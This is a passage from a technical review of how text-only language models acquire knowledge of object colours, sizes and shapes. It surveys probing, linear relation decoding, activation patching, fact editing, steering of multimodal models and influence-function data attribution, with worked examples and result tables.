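Suppose a probe passes all these checks. It was trained on lemons, daffodils and several hundred other things, but not on bananas, and it predicts "yellow" from a text-only model's vector for "banana".

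If the model learned that bananas are yellow from sentences that state it, pretraining will have changed the parameters so that the vector for "banana" makes "yellow" more likely in suitable contexts. The same will have happened with "lemon", and the probe can detect what the two vectors have in common. If the model instead inferred the colour from recipes and paint catalogues, the vector for "banana" still has to make "yellow" more likely in the same contexts. The probe would succeed equally well in both cases, so its success doesn't show which kind of text the model learned the colour from.

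The probe might predict the colour of bananas correctly even if the model had learned nothing about it. "Banana" appears in much the same contexts as "lemon", and the researchers trained the probe with lemons labelled yellow. The probe would then be extending that label from lemons to bananas. Because the training labels come from people who have seen the objects, the result is also weaker evidence against the gap view.

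A probe's failure is also hard to interpret, because the model may store a colour in a form that no weighted sum can extract, and a more complex probe needs more examples than most lists of objects provide. To learn where the model's knowledge comes from, researchers have to compare the probe with something else.

### Probes on word vectors

A useful comparison is to train the same probe on vectors that contain only word statistics, such as the static word vectors that Lewis and colleagues tested for knowledge of animals. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses static word vectors to re-examine earlier claims that language models represent places, dates, pain and emotions.

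In the best-known of these cases, researchers had trained probes on Llama-2's vectors for names to predict the coordinates of about 40,000 places and the death years of about 37,500 historical figures. They took the results as evidence that the model represents the real world. Barenholtz trained the same type of probe on several kinds of vector. $R^2$ is the share of the variation that the predictions account for.

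| Vectors | $R^2$, latitude / longitude | Median error (km) | $R^2$, year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static word vectors (GloVe), averaged over the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 | 0.54 |
| Static vectors for Wikipedia articles | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 | 0.80 |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion parameters | 0.77 / 0.81 | 1,192 | 0.74 |
| Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 | 0.82 |

Word statistics account for much of what the probes found. The Wikipedia vectors do have an advantage, because each belongs to a particular place or person, whereas a language model has to work out which one a name refers to. But they are made without processing sentences, and on this measure they come close to Llama-2 for dates, though Llama-2 is clearly more precise for places.

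Most of the variation in latitude is between countries, so guessing from a place's country alone gives an $R^2$ of 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlated with the true latitudes at only 0.35, compared with 0.06 for GloVe. When Barenholtz held out whole continents, no set of vectors predicted their coordinates better than guessing the average position.

A colour study could use both checks, replacing countries and continents with kinds of object. Its probe could be trained on animals, tools and flowers, then tested on the colours of fruit. If it predicted "yellow" from the vector for "banana", resemblance to lemons couldn't be the reason, because the training set would contain no fruit. If a language model passed this test and static vectors failed, the model would have information that simple word statistics don't supply.

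However, a tie would not favour copying, because the deletion experiments of van Paridon and colleagues suggest that static vectors can also draw on indirect evidence. Barenholtz concludes only that successful decoding can't show that language models have a model of the world, not that they lack one.

None of Barenholtz's own cases is visual, but the paper cites earlier work that recovered people's size ratings from static word vectors. A model may therefore need little more than word statistics to learn that a lion is larger than a book.

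The tests by Oneata and colleagues are more relevant to appearance because their attributes include colours. They scored each probe on how well it identified the objects with an attribute, minus the score expected from guessing based only on how common the attribute was. On average, GloVe scored 39.1 and another set of static vectors, FastText, scored 40.2. The text-only language models DeBERTa and Gemma scored 45.5 and 49.8. A larger corpus can't explain DeBERTa's lead over GloVe, because DeBERTa was trained on 3.1 billion words and GloVe on 840 billion.

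This suggests that language models' vectors contain somewhat more information about objects than static vectors do, but the comparison was not quite even. For the language models, Oneata and colleagues averaged each word's vector over ten sentences from GPT-4o. If one of those sentences mentioned a ripe yellow banana, the vector could have picked up the colour from it. The averages also include many attributes that have nothing to do with appearance.

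### Drawing the shapes of unfamiliar nouns

Magnan and Kozlowski studied shape in Qwen3-1.7B. They paired 2,840 nouns with about 50 simple outlines, such as discs, rods and crescents, and trained an added network to produce an object's outline from its name. The network compares the model's internal representation of a new noun with those of the training nouns and blends the outlines of the most similar ones. The researchers tested it on nouns outside the training data, such as "umbrella", "croissant" and "crayon".

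For 32 new nouns whose shapes resembled one of the 50 outlines, the closest basic shape was correct 74 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for the training nouns. With only 32 new nouns, the margin of error on the 74 percent is about 15 points either way. The drawn and correct outlines shared 79 percent of their combined area for the new nouns and 91 percent for the training nouns. The method did worse on a heart, a spoon and a T-shape, which were not among the basic outlines.

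Magnan and Kozlowski conclude that the pretrained model already contained knowledge of what the new objects look like. Their results fit this, but they also trained the language model's own layers at a low learning rate, so the experiment isn't a pure probe and some of the ability may have come from that training. They don't report the same test with static word vectors or with outlines assigned at random. A match between "pizza" and "pancake" would produce a disc even if the model had only learned that both are round foods people eat hot, which it might have learned from explicit statements in text.

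### Objects on which text and people disagree

Probes are most informative on objects for which phrase counts and people's judgments differ. For about 111 of CoDa's 198 single-colour objects, the colour word used most often with the object's name in Google Books is not people's first choice.

We could train a probe on the 87 and test it on the 111. Its training labels would then favour neither the colours that people chose nor the colours that writers mention. A probe trained on people's ratings for all kinds of objects, by contrast, might learn to correct for what writers tend to mention. If the probe trained on the 87 mostly gave the colours that people chose, the model's vectors would contain more than the phrase counts do. If it mostly gave the colours that writers mention, that would support the narrow version of the copying view.

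The test would be noisy with so few training objects. Some of the disagreements may also come from names that rarely follow a colour word in books, so their counts depend on a handful of phrases. If the result favoured people's choices, either inference or copying from rare sentences such as "bananas are yellow" could explain it equally well. It would agree with the results of CoDa's cloze prompts for the largest text-only models, without depending on the wording of a question.

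### Dating the knowledge with checkpoints

Training a probe on successive checkpoints shows when a colour becomes readable. If researchers also know the order of the training text, they can check what the model had been trained on by then. Suppose a probe could read "red" from the vector for "passata" at a checkpoint before any training sentence had given passata's colour. The model could not have copied the colour from a sentence, but the probe might still have relied on passata's resemblance to tomatoes.

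Comparing checkpoints shows only roughly when a model learned something. Early checkpoints of OLMo, for example, come after 41 billion and 104 billion tokens. A statement that occurs once in every billion tokens would occur about 63 times between them, so the comparison can't single out a passage. Vectors also change throughout training, so each checkpoint needs its own probe, and accuracy may rise because the model stores a colour in a simpler form rather than because it has just learned it. Voita and Titov cite a 2019 study by Saphra and Lopez that found probes unsuitable for understanding how learning unfolds.

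### Linear relations and how often words occur together

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, avoided part of this problem by analysing the model's own computation instead of training a classifier. They took relations such as the one between a country and its capital, and asked whether a single linear formula could describe how the model gets from one to the other:

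$$\mathbf{o}\approx\beta W\mathbf{s}+\mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{s}$ is the vector for the subject ("France") at a middle layer, and $\mathbf{o}$ is the final vector from which the model predicts the object ("Paris"). The matrix $W$ records how much each number in $\mathbf{o}$ changes when each number in $\mathbf{s}$ changes slightly, averaged over eight examples. The scaling factor $\beta$ is chosen for each relation. The method worked about as well when the model had answered the eight examples wrongly, so it can also be applied to early checkpoints.

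If the formula captures the relation, it should also work in reverse. Merullo and colleagues used it to calculate how to change the vector for Miles Davis so that the model would output "guitar" instead of "trumpet" as his instrument. They call the share of such edits that succeed "causality." For fruit, a successful edit might change the vector for "coconut" so that the model outputs "yellow" instead of "brown" as the color of its outside.

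They then counted how often the subject and object of each fact appeared in the same stretch of training text. For OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, they searched about 2 trillion tokens for roughly 10,000 terms and matched the counts to eight checkpoints. For GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, they had only totals for the whole corpus.

Causality had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subject and object appeared together, compared with 0.66 for how often the subject appeared and 0.59 for the object. Causality was consistently above 0.9 once the average pair in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times for the larger OLMo, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for the smaller OLMo. Whether a relation reached this threshold early or late in training made no difference. These thresholds are averages for whole relations, not the number of repetitions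 needed for one fact.

A model can also recall facts without such a formula. Given five examples, the larger OLMo named the correct constellation for 84 percent of stars, but only 44 percent of the edits worked. Stars and their constellations had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

Merullo and colleagues also tried to use a model to estimate how often an object's name occurred in its training corpus. They trained a regression model on measures of how well the linear formula worked and tested it on relations it had not seen. About 70 percent of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, about 30 percentage points more than for estimates based on the language model's accuracy and the probabilities it gave to correct answers. When they fitted the regression to OLMo and applied it to GPT-J, 65 percent of the estimates were still that close.

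The regression's estimates for single terms could be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in GPT-J's corpus, but the regression estimated 5,826 when Merullo and colleagues used Prince William as the subject and 131 when they used Prince Harry. It was also hardly better than a simple average at estimating how often two terms occur together. We would need that kind of estimate to find out from a closed model how often its corpus pairs "banana" with "yellow".

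The link between co-occurrence and linear formulas is weak evidence for copying, because frequent pairs tend to have more of every kind of evidence. A corpus that often mentions France and Paris together probably contains many direct statements that Paris is the capital, and also many travel guides from which a reader could infer it. The thresholds are even less informative about everyday colours. A pair reaches 1,000 occurrences in 2 trillion tokens if it appears once per 2 billion tokens, and "banana" almost certainly appears at least that often with both "yellow" and "green".

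Most of the relations concern countries, companies and people, so the results may not carry over to how things look. Merullo and colleagues also examined eight commonsense relations in the larger OLMo, including the outside colour of fruit, and found a correlation of only 0.42 across them. They advise against interpreting these results like the factual ones, because two words can appear together without any mention of the relation between them. For example, a recipe that puts a banana in a green bowl contains both "banana" and "green" but doesn't give the banana's colour. They also make no causal claims about frequency, because testing those would require pretraining the model again on altered text.

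## Does locating the knowledge inside the network reveal its source?

A probe may read "yellow" from the vector for "banana" even if the model doesn't use that information when it answers. In component attribution, researchers test whether the model uses it by changing something inside the network and measuring the effect on the answer.

Most language models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the vector. If $h_i^{(l)}$ is the vector of token $i$ after layer $l$, then

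$$h_i^{(l)}=h_i^{(l-1)}+a_i^{(l)}+m_i^{(l)}$$

where $a$ is the contribution of attention and $m$ that of the MLP. Researchers can change the whole vector or only one of the two contributions.

### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching compares three runs of the same model on the same sentence, here "The colour of a banana is". The probabilities below are invented.

1. In the clean run, the model processes the sentence as usual and the researcher saves every vector. "Yellow" gets a probability of 0.60.
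2. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the initial vector for "banana" and leaves the other words alone. The model can still tell that a colour should follow, but has lost track of the object, and the probability of "yellow" falls to 0.10.
3. In the restored run, the researcher repeats the corrupted run with the same noise, but at one token and one layer puts back the vector saved from the clean run. The later layers then continue as normal. The probability rises to 0.35.

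If $P$, $P_*$ and $P_{*,h}$ are the probabilities of "yellow" in the three runs, the total effect of the noise and the indirect effect of the restored vector $h$ are

$$\text{TE}=P-P_*=0.50\qquad\qquad \text{IE}(h)=P_{*,h}-P_*=0.25$$

This one vector therefore restores half of what the noise removed. Repeating the third step for every token and layer produces a map of where the information passes through the network. For six tokens and 48 layers, that takes 288 restored runs. The effects on the map can add up to more than the noise removed, because the same information passes through many layers.

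The result depends on how the researcher corrupts the sentence. Replacing "banana" with "carrot" instead of adding noise would show which vectors, when restored, move the answer from "orange" to "yellow". Replacing it with "lemon" would show nothing about colour, because the answer would still be "yellow". Restoring a vector tests whether it is enough to bring the answer back, while switching a component off tests whether the model can answer correctly without it. If a component has a backup elsewhere in the network, restoring its output may bring the answer back even though the model can still answer correctly with the component switched off.

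### How models recall facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, applied this method to the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, using 1,000 factual statements such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle." Adding noise to the subject's name lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring only the vector for the name's last token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring only the MLPs' contribution recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues proposed that MLPs in the middle layers store facts about a subject, and that attention in later layers copies them to the end of the sentence.

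Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, instead blocked attention between chosen tokens in GPT-2 and GPT-J. Blocking attention from the last token of the sentence to the subject's name in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words at earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 percent.

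Their account has three steps when applied to the banana. First, the MLPs in the early layers enrich the vector for "banana" with many related concepts, perhaps including "peel", "fruit" and "yellow". Attention then gives the last token the information that the sentence is about colour. Finally, attention in later layers uses this information to extract "yellow" from the enriched vector.

Geva and colleagues measured enrichment by taking the 50 vocabulary items that scored highest for a subject's vector and checking how many occurred in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For the initial vectors, averaged over the name, the share was 4 percent in GPT-2 and 12 percent in GPT-J, and it rose to almost half in later layers. The measure counts any word that occurs in those paragraphs, so "green" would count for a banana as much as "yellow", and it can't separate what is true of a subject from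 what writers happen to mention with it.

The details of this account are now mainly of historical interest, since it is based on models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, but its outline is still in use. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) describes recall as enrichment followed by extraction, with a lookup that depends largely on the subject's name and little on the words before it. Later work has revised three parts of the account.

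The components that hold the facts may differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-type models but finds that Qwen models rely more on attention. It attributes the difference to architecture, although the two families also learned from different text.

Another concerns how evenly a model enriches a subject. Rohweder and colleagues estimated what Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter model was ready to output about an entity after the neutral phrase "is known for". The higher this estimate ranked the model's answers to specific questions, such as a country's capital, the better a linear formula of the kind Merullo and colleagues used could reproduce those answers. The correlation across 28 relations was 0.74. The formula matched the model's own answer for 87.5 percent of capitals but only 7.5 percent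 of people's fathers. Facts that a name readily brings up are therefore easier to extract with such a formula. All 28 relations concern named things such as countries, companies and people, so it is unclear where a banana's colour would fall, though people seldom write that bananas are known for being yellow.

The third revision adds intermediate steps, which researchers now map with attribution graphs. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs that represents the MLPs' computation with sparse features. These are patterns of activity that each respond to something fairly specific, and only a few are active at a time. For a given prompt, the researchers then calculate how much each active feature contributes to the others and to the answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku with a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became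 active as an intermediate step toward the answer "Austin", and when the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a more direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use both routes at once. Such graphs describe the substitute, which only approximates the original model.

### Few causal studies of appearance

No published study appears to use activation patching or attribution graphs to trace how a text-only model recalls colours, sizes or shapes. Most studies of colour examine only the models' answers. Paik and colleagues compared the probabilities of colour words, and *Is BERT Blind?* (2023) did the same for fruits, vegetables and other things with a typical colour.

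*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) came closer. It introduced the linear formula just mentioned and the causal test that Merullo and colleagues used, which edits a subject's vector. Its dataset of more than 10,000 facts across 47 relations includes "banana, has color, yellow." The formula reproduced most of the model's answers for 48 percent of the relations. It worked much less well on the subject's initial vector, before the early layers had enriched it.

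Gupta, Mondal and colleagues (2023), in *Editing Common Sense in Transformers*, applied patching to everyday knowledge, though not to knowledge of appearance. They asked two sizes of GPT-2 whether statements such as "Sunglasses block sun" were plausible. Without extra training, the models did poorly and patching revealed no pattern. After the researchers trained the models on the task, patching showed clear effects at the subject, verb and object, whereas work on encyclopedic facts had concentrated on the subject. Patching can locate only knowledge that a model can express, and the extra training may have created some of the pattern.

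### Locating a fact and editing it

Meng and colleagues tested their proposal by changing the parameters of a single MLP so that the model would place the Space Needle in Paris. Their editing method, ROME, worked well, which seemed to confirm that they had found where the model stored such facts.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that a successful edit is weak evidence of where a model stores a fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J knew, used patching to find the layers that mattered for each, and edited each fact at nine layers. If a successful edit shows where a fact is, edits should work best at the layers that patching picks out. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between patching results and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of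 the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the patching results raised this to 94.8 percent.

Edits at layer 6 achieved 99 percent of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability, and edits at every other layer tested except the last achieved more than 96 percent. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing and strengthening facts, and used other editing methods, but the patching results never explained more than an extra 3.2 percent of the variation in how well the edits worked. The researchers suggest that a vector accumulates information over many layers, so an edit at one layer can override what others contribute.

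So if someone makes a model answer "blue" by editing layer 6, that doesn't show that "yellow" was stored there. Hase and colleagues still think patching can identify which vectors carry a fact while the model processes a sentence. Their results come from short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters, and may not hold for larger models.

Editing also shows that a stored fact reveals little about its origin. An edited model places the Space Needle in Paris, though it did not learn this from its training text. A researcher who later patched that model's activations without knowing about the edit might find the false fact in a middle MLP and assume it came from the training text.

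### Memory against a picture

The most detailed causal study of colour and size, *Pixels Versus Priors* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2025), tests multimodal models with pictures that contradict the models' memory of how things look. Its dataset, Visual CounterFact, contains 575 ordinary pictures of objects with a typical colour, such as a red strawberry, and 575 copies with the hue changed but the texture and shading kept, such as a blue strawberry. Another 877 pairs of pictures concern size. In the altered versions, a fly may be larger than a strawberry.

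The researchers chose objects for which at least 30 percent of people in an earlier study had listed a particular colour, and added other objects whose colours came from GPT-4o. For each altered picture, they picked a colour to which one of the tested models assigned a low probability for that object.

The researchers asked three multimodal models, each with about 7 billion parameters, either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?" For a blue strawberry, the right answer to the first question is "blue" and to the second "red". The table shows the percentage of right answers about colour.

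| Model | "This", ordinary picture | "This", recoloured | "Most", ordinary picture | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82.1 | 81.7 | 84.2 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85.2 | 83.7 | 87.1 | 47.5 |
| Janus-Pro | 86.8 | 82.6 | 84.5 | 43.3 |

The models could report the colour in front of them, but a recoloured picture often led them to answer wrongly about strawberries in general. The effect was larger for size. Qwen2-VL's accuracy on "most" questions fell from 96.6 to 23.2 percent, and LLaVA-Next's from 89.5 to 32.2 percent. The high scores with ordinary pictures don't measure memory, because a model can get those answers right just by describing the picture.

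Golovanevsky and colleagues applied the model's final step, which turns a vector into word probabilities, to the vectors of earlier layers to see how the answer develops. With a "most" question and a recoloured picture, the usual colour often gained probability in the middle to late layers of LLaVA-Next before the colour in the picture overtook it. The lead switched between the two colours in 58 percent of colour examples for LLaVA-Next, but in only 25 percent for Qwen2-VL and 11 percent for Janus-Pro. In Janus-Pro, switches towards the usual colour were also more common than switches towards the picture. These results are more mixed than the general pattern the paper describes, in which models start from memory and switch to the picture.

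The researchers then tried to control which answer won. For each recoloured picture, they recorded the last token's vector at layer $l$ for both questions and averaged the differences over $D$ pictures:

$$S^{(l)}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(h_i^{(l),\text{this}}-h_i^{(l),\text{most}}\right)$$

This average is a steering vector. Adding it to the last token's vector at several neighbouring layers makes the model rely more on the picture, and subtracting it makes the model rely more on memory. The table gives the percentage of initially wrong answers that steering corrected.

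| Model | Colour, towards picture | Colour, towards memory | Size, towards picture | Size, towards memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 89.9 | 57.2 | 66.9 | 27.6 |
| Qwen2-VL | 93.6 | 56.8 | 85.5 | 52.4 |
| Janus-Pro | 94.0 | 46.3 | 71.4 | 45.2 |

Steering towards the picture worked for 92.5 percent of colours and 74.6 percent of sizes on average. Steering towards memory was harder but still recovered about half of the colours, so many wrong answers to "most" questions did not come from a lack of knowledge. The steering vector also increased the models' attention to the picture much more than changing the question did.

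Multimodal models don't always answer according to the image. Chen and colleagues showed three other models greyscale photographs and asked for the colour of the object shown. The right answer was grey, but the models gave it only 15 to 23 percent of the time, perhaps because they filled in a colour from memory or prefer other colour words. A similar conflict arises in text-only models when a prompt contradicts what they have learned. Jin (2024), in *Causality for Natural Language Processing*, calls this a competition of mechanisms and finds that changing attention at certain positions can control how strongly each mechanism affects the answer.

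Golovanevsky and colleagues define the models' memory as associations in language memorised during pretraining, but they don't test where that memory came from. All three models learned from pictures as well as text, so captions, recipes or photographs could have taught them that strawberries are red. The experiment shows which source of information prevails when a model answers a question, but the same result would be possible whichever of these had taught it the colour.

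### The same mechanism from different text

Patching a text-only model would run into the same problem. Suppose one corpus states many times that passata is red, and another only implies it. Two models, one trained on each, could both add "red" to the vector for "passata" in their early layers and extract it with attention in later ones, so patching could give the same map for both.

Bayes' rule makes the limit more precise. If $M$ is the mechanism that researchers find, the odds that the model inferred the colour rather than copied it are

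$$\frac{P(\text{inferred}\mid M)}{P(\text{copied}\mid M)}=\frac{P(M\mid\text{inferred})}{P(M\mid\text{copied})}\times\frac{P(\text{inferred})}{P(\text{copied})}$$

If both histories are equally likely to produce $M$, the first fraction on the right is 1 and finding $M$ doesn't change the odds. Enrichment followed by extraction is probably close to this case, since we would expect it after almost any training that links a name with a colour. If a mechanism were three times as likely after inference, finding it would turn even odds into three to one in favour of inference. Nobody seems to have measured such a ratio for colour. Measuring it would require models whose training text the researchers control.

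### Through the category or straight from the name

Some mechanisms should be better evidence of the knowledge's source than others. If a model works out passata's colour from its ingredients, features for tomatoes should become active after it reads "passata" and before it answers "red". Researchers could replace these with features for spinach, much as the Anthropic team replaced features for Texas with features for California. If the answer changed to "green", that would show that it depends on the ingredient. If it stayed "red", the model would probably be going straight from the name to the colour, or have another route as a backup.

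If the network represents tomatoes as a step between the word "passata" and its colour, that would be evidence against the view that the model only repeats a sentence about passata's colour. It would be weaker evidence that the model infers the colour, because word association could involve the same step. The question about passata made from unripe tomatoes would help distinguish inference from association. If the network gets the colour directly from the name, that would fit copying better, but the model could also have inferred the colour during training and then stored it.

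Hippos, which half of the blind participants thought had fur, would suit this test better than bananas. In a model that correctly says hippos have bare skin, an attribution graph might show features for mammals pushing the answer towards "fur" while features for hippos push it towards "skin". The model would then be using both a general rule about mammals and a specific fact about hippos, even though its answer would be the same if it had only memorised the fact.

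## Can an answer be traced to the text that taught it?

The passages that most influenced a model's answer should state the banana's colour if the model copied it, but most of them should only imply the colour if the model inferred it. Researchers look for these passages mainly with influence functions, which need only the finished model. Statisticians introduced influence functions in the 1970s, and machine-learning researchers have applied them to neural networks since 2017.

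### From removing a sentence to a formula

Let $z_1,\dots,z_n$ be the training sentences, and let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss, the penalty a model with parameters $\theta$ receives on sentence $z$. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) derives the influence function in four steps.

1. Assume that training has found the parameters $\theta^*$ with the lowest possible average loss. The gradient of a sentence's loss lists how much that loss changes when each parameter increases slightly. At a minimum, the gradients of all the sentences average to zero.
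2. Change the weight of one sentence $z$ by adding $\epsilon L(z,\theta)$ to the average loss. Setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ removes the sentence. The best parameters for a given weight, $\theta_\epsilon$, satisfy
$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla L(z_i,\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\,\nabla L(z,\theta_\epsilon)=0$$
3. Differentiate this equation with respect to $\epsilon$ at $\epsilon=0$. The result is
$$\frac{d\theta_\epsilon}{d\epsilon}=-H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$
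where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
4. Multiply by $-1/n$ to estimate how the parameters change when the sentence is gone, then by the gradient of the query $q$ to turn that into a change in the query's loss:
$$I(z,q)=\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta^*)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta^*)$$

Here the query is "The colour of a banana is yellow", with the loss calculated only on "yellow". A positive score means that the loss would be higher without the training sentence, so that sentence supported the answer.

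The training gradient gives the direction in which the parameters would move if the sentence were missing. The inverse Hessian determines how far they would move. They would move a short way in directions where the loss on the whole corpus curves sharply and a long way where it is nearly flat. The query gradient shows how much that movement would affect the answer "yellow".

### Ten sentences about a banana

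Suppose a model has only one parameter, $\theta$. It gives "yellow" the probability $p=1/(1+e^{-\theta})$ and "green" the remainder. It is trained on ten sentences about the colour of a banana, eight ending in "yellow" and two in "green". After training, $p=0.8$.

The gradient is $-(1-p)=-0.2$ for each "yellow" sentence and $p=0.8$ for each "green" one, so the ten gradients add up to zero. The Hessian is $p(1-p)=0.16$. The estimated effect of removing one "yellow" sentence on the loss for "yellow" is therefore

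$$I=\frac{1}{10}\times\frac{(-0.2)\times(-0.2)}{0.16}=0.025$$

We can check this estimate by retraining on the remaining nine sentences. Seven of them end in "yellow", so $p$ falls to 7/9 and the loss rises from $-\ln 0.8=0.223$ to $-\ln(7/9)=0.251$. The exact increase is 0.028, so the estimate is about 11 percent too low.

Removing a "green" sentence lowers the loss on "yellow" by an estimated 0.100, close to the exact value of 0.105. Each "green" sentence therefore has four times as much influence as each "yellow" one, in the opposite direction. If we ranked the sentences by the size of their influence, ignoring the sign, the two "green" sentences would come first, even though they contradict the answer.

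The estimates are much worse for groups of sentences. The scores of the eight "yellow" sentences add up to 0.2, but a model retrained without them would have only "green" sentences to learn from, and its loss on "yellow" would grow without limit. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) warn in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* that in real corpora, too, the scores of single documents don't add up to the effect of removing them together. This matters most for common facts, because many documents give the same evidence for them.

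### Where networks break the assumptions

The one-parameter model meets all the conditions of the derivation. Its loss has a single minimum, training reaches it, and the loss curves upwards on both sides. Large networks usually meet none of these conditions. Developers stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, and the loss is flat or curves downwards in many directions, so $H$ may have no inverse or one that gives meaningless results.

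The standard fix, called damping, adds a constant to the curvature in every direction. In the toy example, adding 0.04 would raise the curvature from 0.16 to 0.20 and lower the score from 0.025 to 0.020. In a network with many parameters, damping changes some scores more than others. Sindlinger and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such fixes make influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining without the sentence. A damped score is closer to how the finished model would respond if the sentence had slightly more weight.

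Even exact retraining wouldn't give a fixed number to compare with the estimate. Two training runs on the same text can differ because of random starting parameters or the order of the sentences, and this difference may well be larger than the effect of one sentence among billions.

Some newer methods follow the whole course of training, so they don't need to assume that it reached a minimum, but they make other assumptions. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, point out that the usual formula assumes a simple training algorithm called SGD, whereas developers train almost all modern models with AdamW. They compared the formula's estimates with the exact effect of leaving an example out of one training step. For GPT-2 trained further on Wikipedia text, the rank correlation was between 0.37 and 0.48, depending on the learning rate, which sets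 the size of each adjustment. A formula for AdamW raised it to between 0.73 and 0.84. For the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.33 with the usual formula and between 0.28 and 0.67 with the AdamW formula.

The remaining errors grew with the learning rate and with the number of training steps after the example. A model probably learns the colour of bananas early in pretraining, when the learning rate is high and hundreds of thousands of steps are still to come, so these methods should do worst on facts like this.

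### Cheaper approximations

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion times a billion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. The main methods differ in what they use in its place.

Gradient similarity leaves out the Hessian and compares the two gradients directly, as if the loss curved equally in every direction. This multiplies all the scores by the same factor when there is only one parameter, but with many parameters it can change their order, because the comparison depends mostly on a few directions where gradients tend to be large.

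*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduced TrackStar, which estimates the curvature from the gradients themselves. It divides each parameter's gradient by its typical size and compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers. It then gives less weight to components that most of the queries share, such as those produced by the wording of a question template. Finally, it scales every gradient to the same length, so that passages with unusually large gradients don't rank at the top for every query.

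K-FAC estimates the curvature separately for each of the network's weight matrices. It replaces the exact curvature matrix with two much smaller ones, one computed from the weight matrix's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. For a 1,024-by-1,024 weight matrix, the exact curvature matrix has about 1.1 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have about 2.1 million in total. EK-FAC adds a correction to K-FAC.

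All these methods still need a gradient for every passage they score. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues estimate in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) that ranking a full pretraining corpus for one question with EK-FAC would take about as much computation as pretraining the model. Most studies therefore rank a small sample of the corpus and can miss the passages that influenced the answer most.

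### Searching for matching words

Text search takes far less computation because it doesn't use the model. BM25, a formula from the 1990s, scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, gives rarer words more weight and corrects for the passage's length. If the query were "The colour of a banana is yellow", "banana" would count for more than "yellow" because fewer passages contain it. An advertisement for a yellow, banana-shaped telephone would score well even if the model had learned nothing from it.

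Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) developed *OLMoTrace*, which uses an index to quickly search trillions of training tokens for the longest stretches of a model's output that occur there word for word. It then uses BM25 to rank the documents that contain them. Because the matches must be exact, rewording can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but beyond 15 tokens its scores for ranking the true source were 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method's, because every new name interrupted the match.

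OLMoTrace should easily find copies of "bananas are yellow", which is short and has few common variants. It would not connect the model's answer with a recipe's instruction to wait until the peel has no green left. Word matching is therefore useful for checking whether a corpus contains direct evidence, but it can't show that the model learned from that evidence.

### A test with known sources

To check whether influence functions find the right text, researchers need a fact whose source they know. Sindlinger and colleagues split a corpus into sentences that contain certain facts and all the others. They trained one model on the whole corpus and another, with the same starting parameters, on only the other sentences. If the first model knows a fact and the second doesn't, the first should have learned it from the sentences the second never saw, and a good attribution method should rank those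 sentences highly.

The facts came from BEAR, a test of 7,731 relations between named entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. BEAR includes three wordings of each relation, and the model ranks an average of about 32 possible answers. The researchers counted a fact as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first for all three wordings.

They limited the analysis to facts whose two entities appear together at least ten times in the training text. For each of these facts that the full model had learned, they removed every sentence that named both entities. They also removed sentences that named only one of them, if the corpus mentioned that entity fewer than 30,000 times. They did this for English Wikipedia and for a sample of Common Corpus, a collection of openly licensed text.

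| | Common Corpus sample | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 5.6 billion | 4.8 billion |
| Facts with enough supporting text | 601 | 3,221 |
| Learned by the full model | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| Learned by the filtered model | 15.1% | 17.3% |
| Facts that only the full model learned | 52 | 261 |
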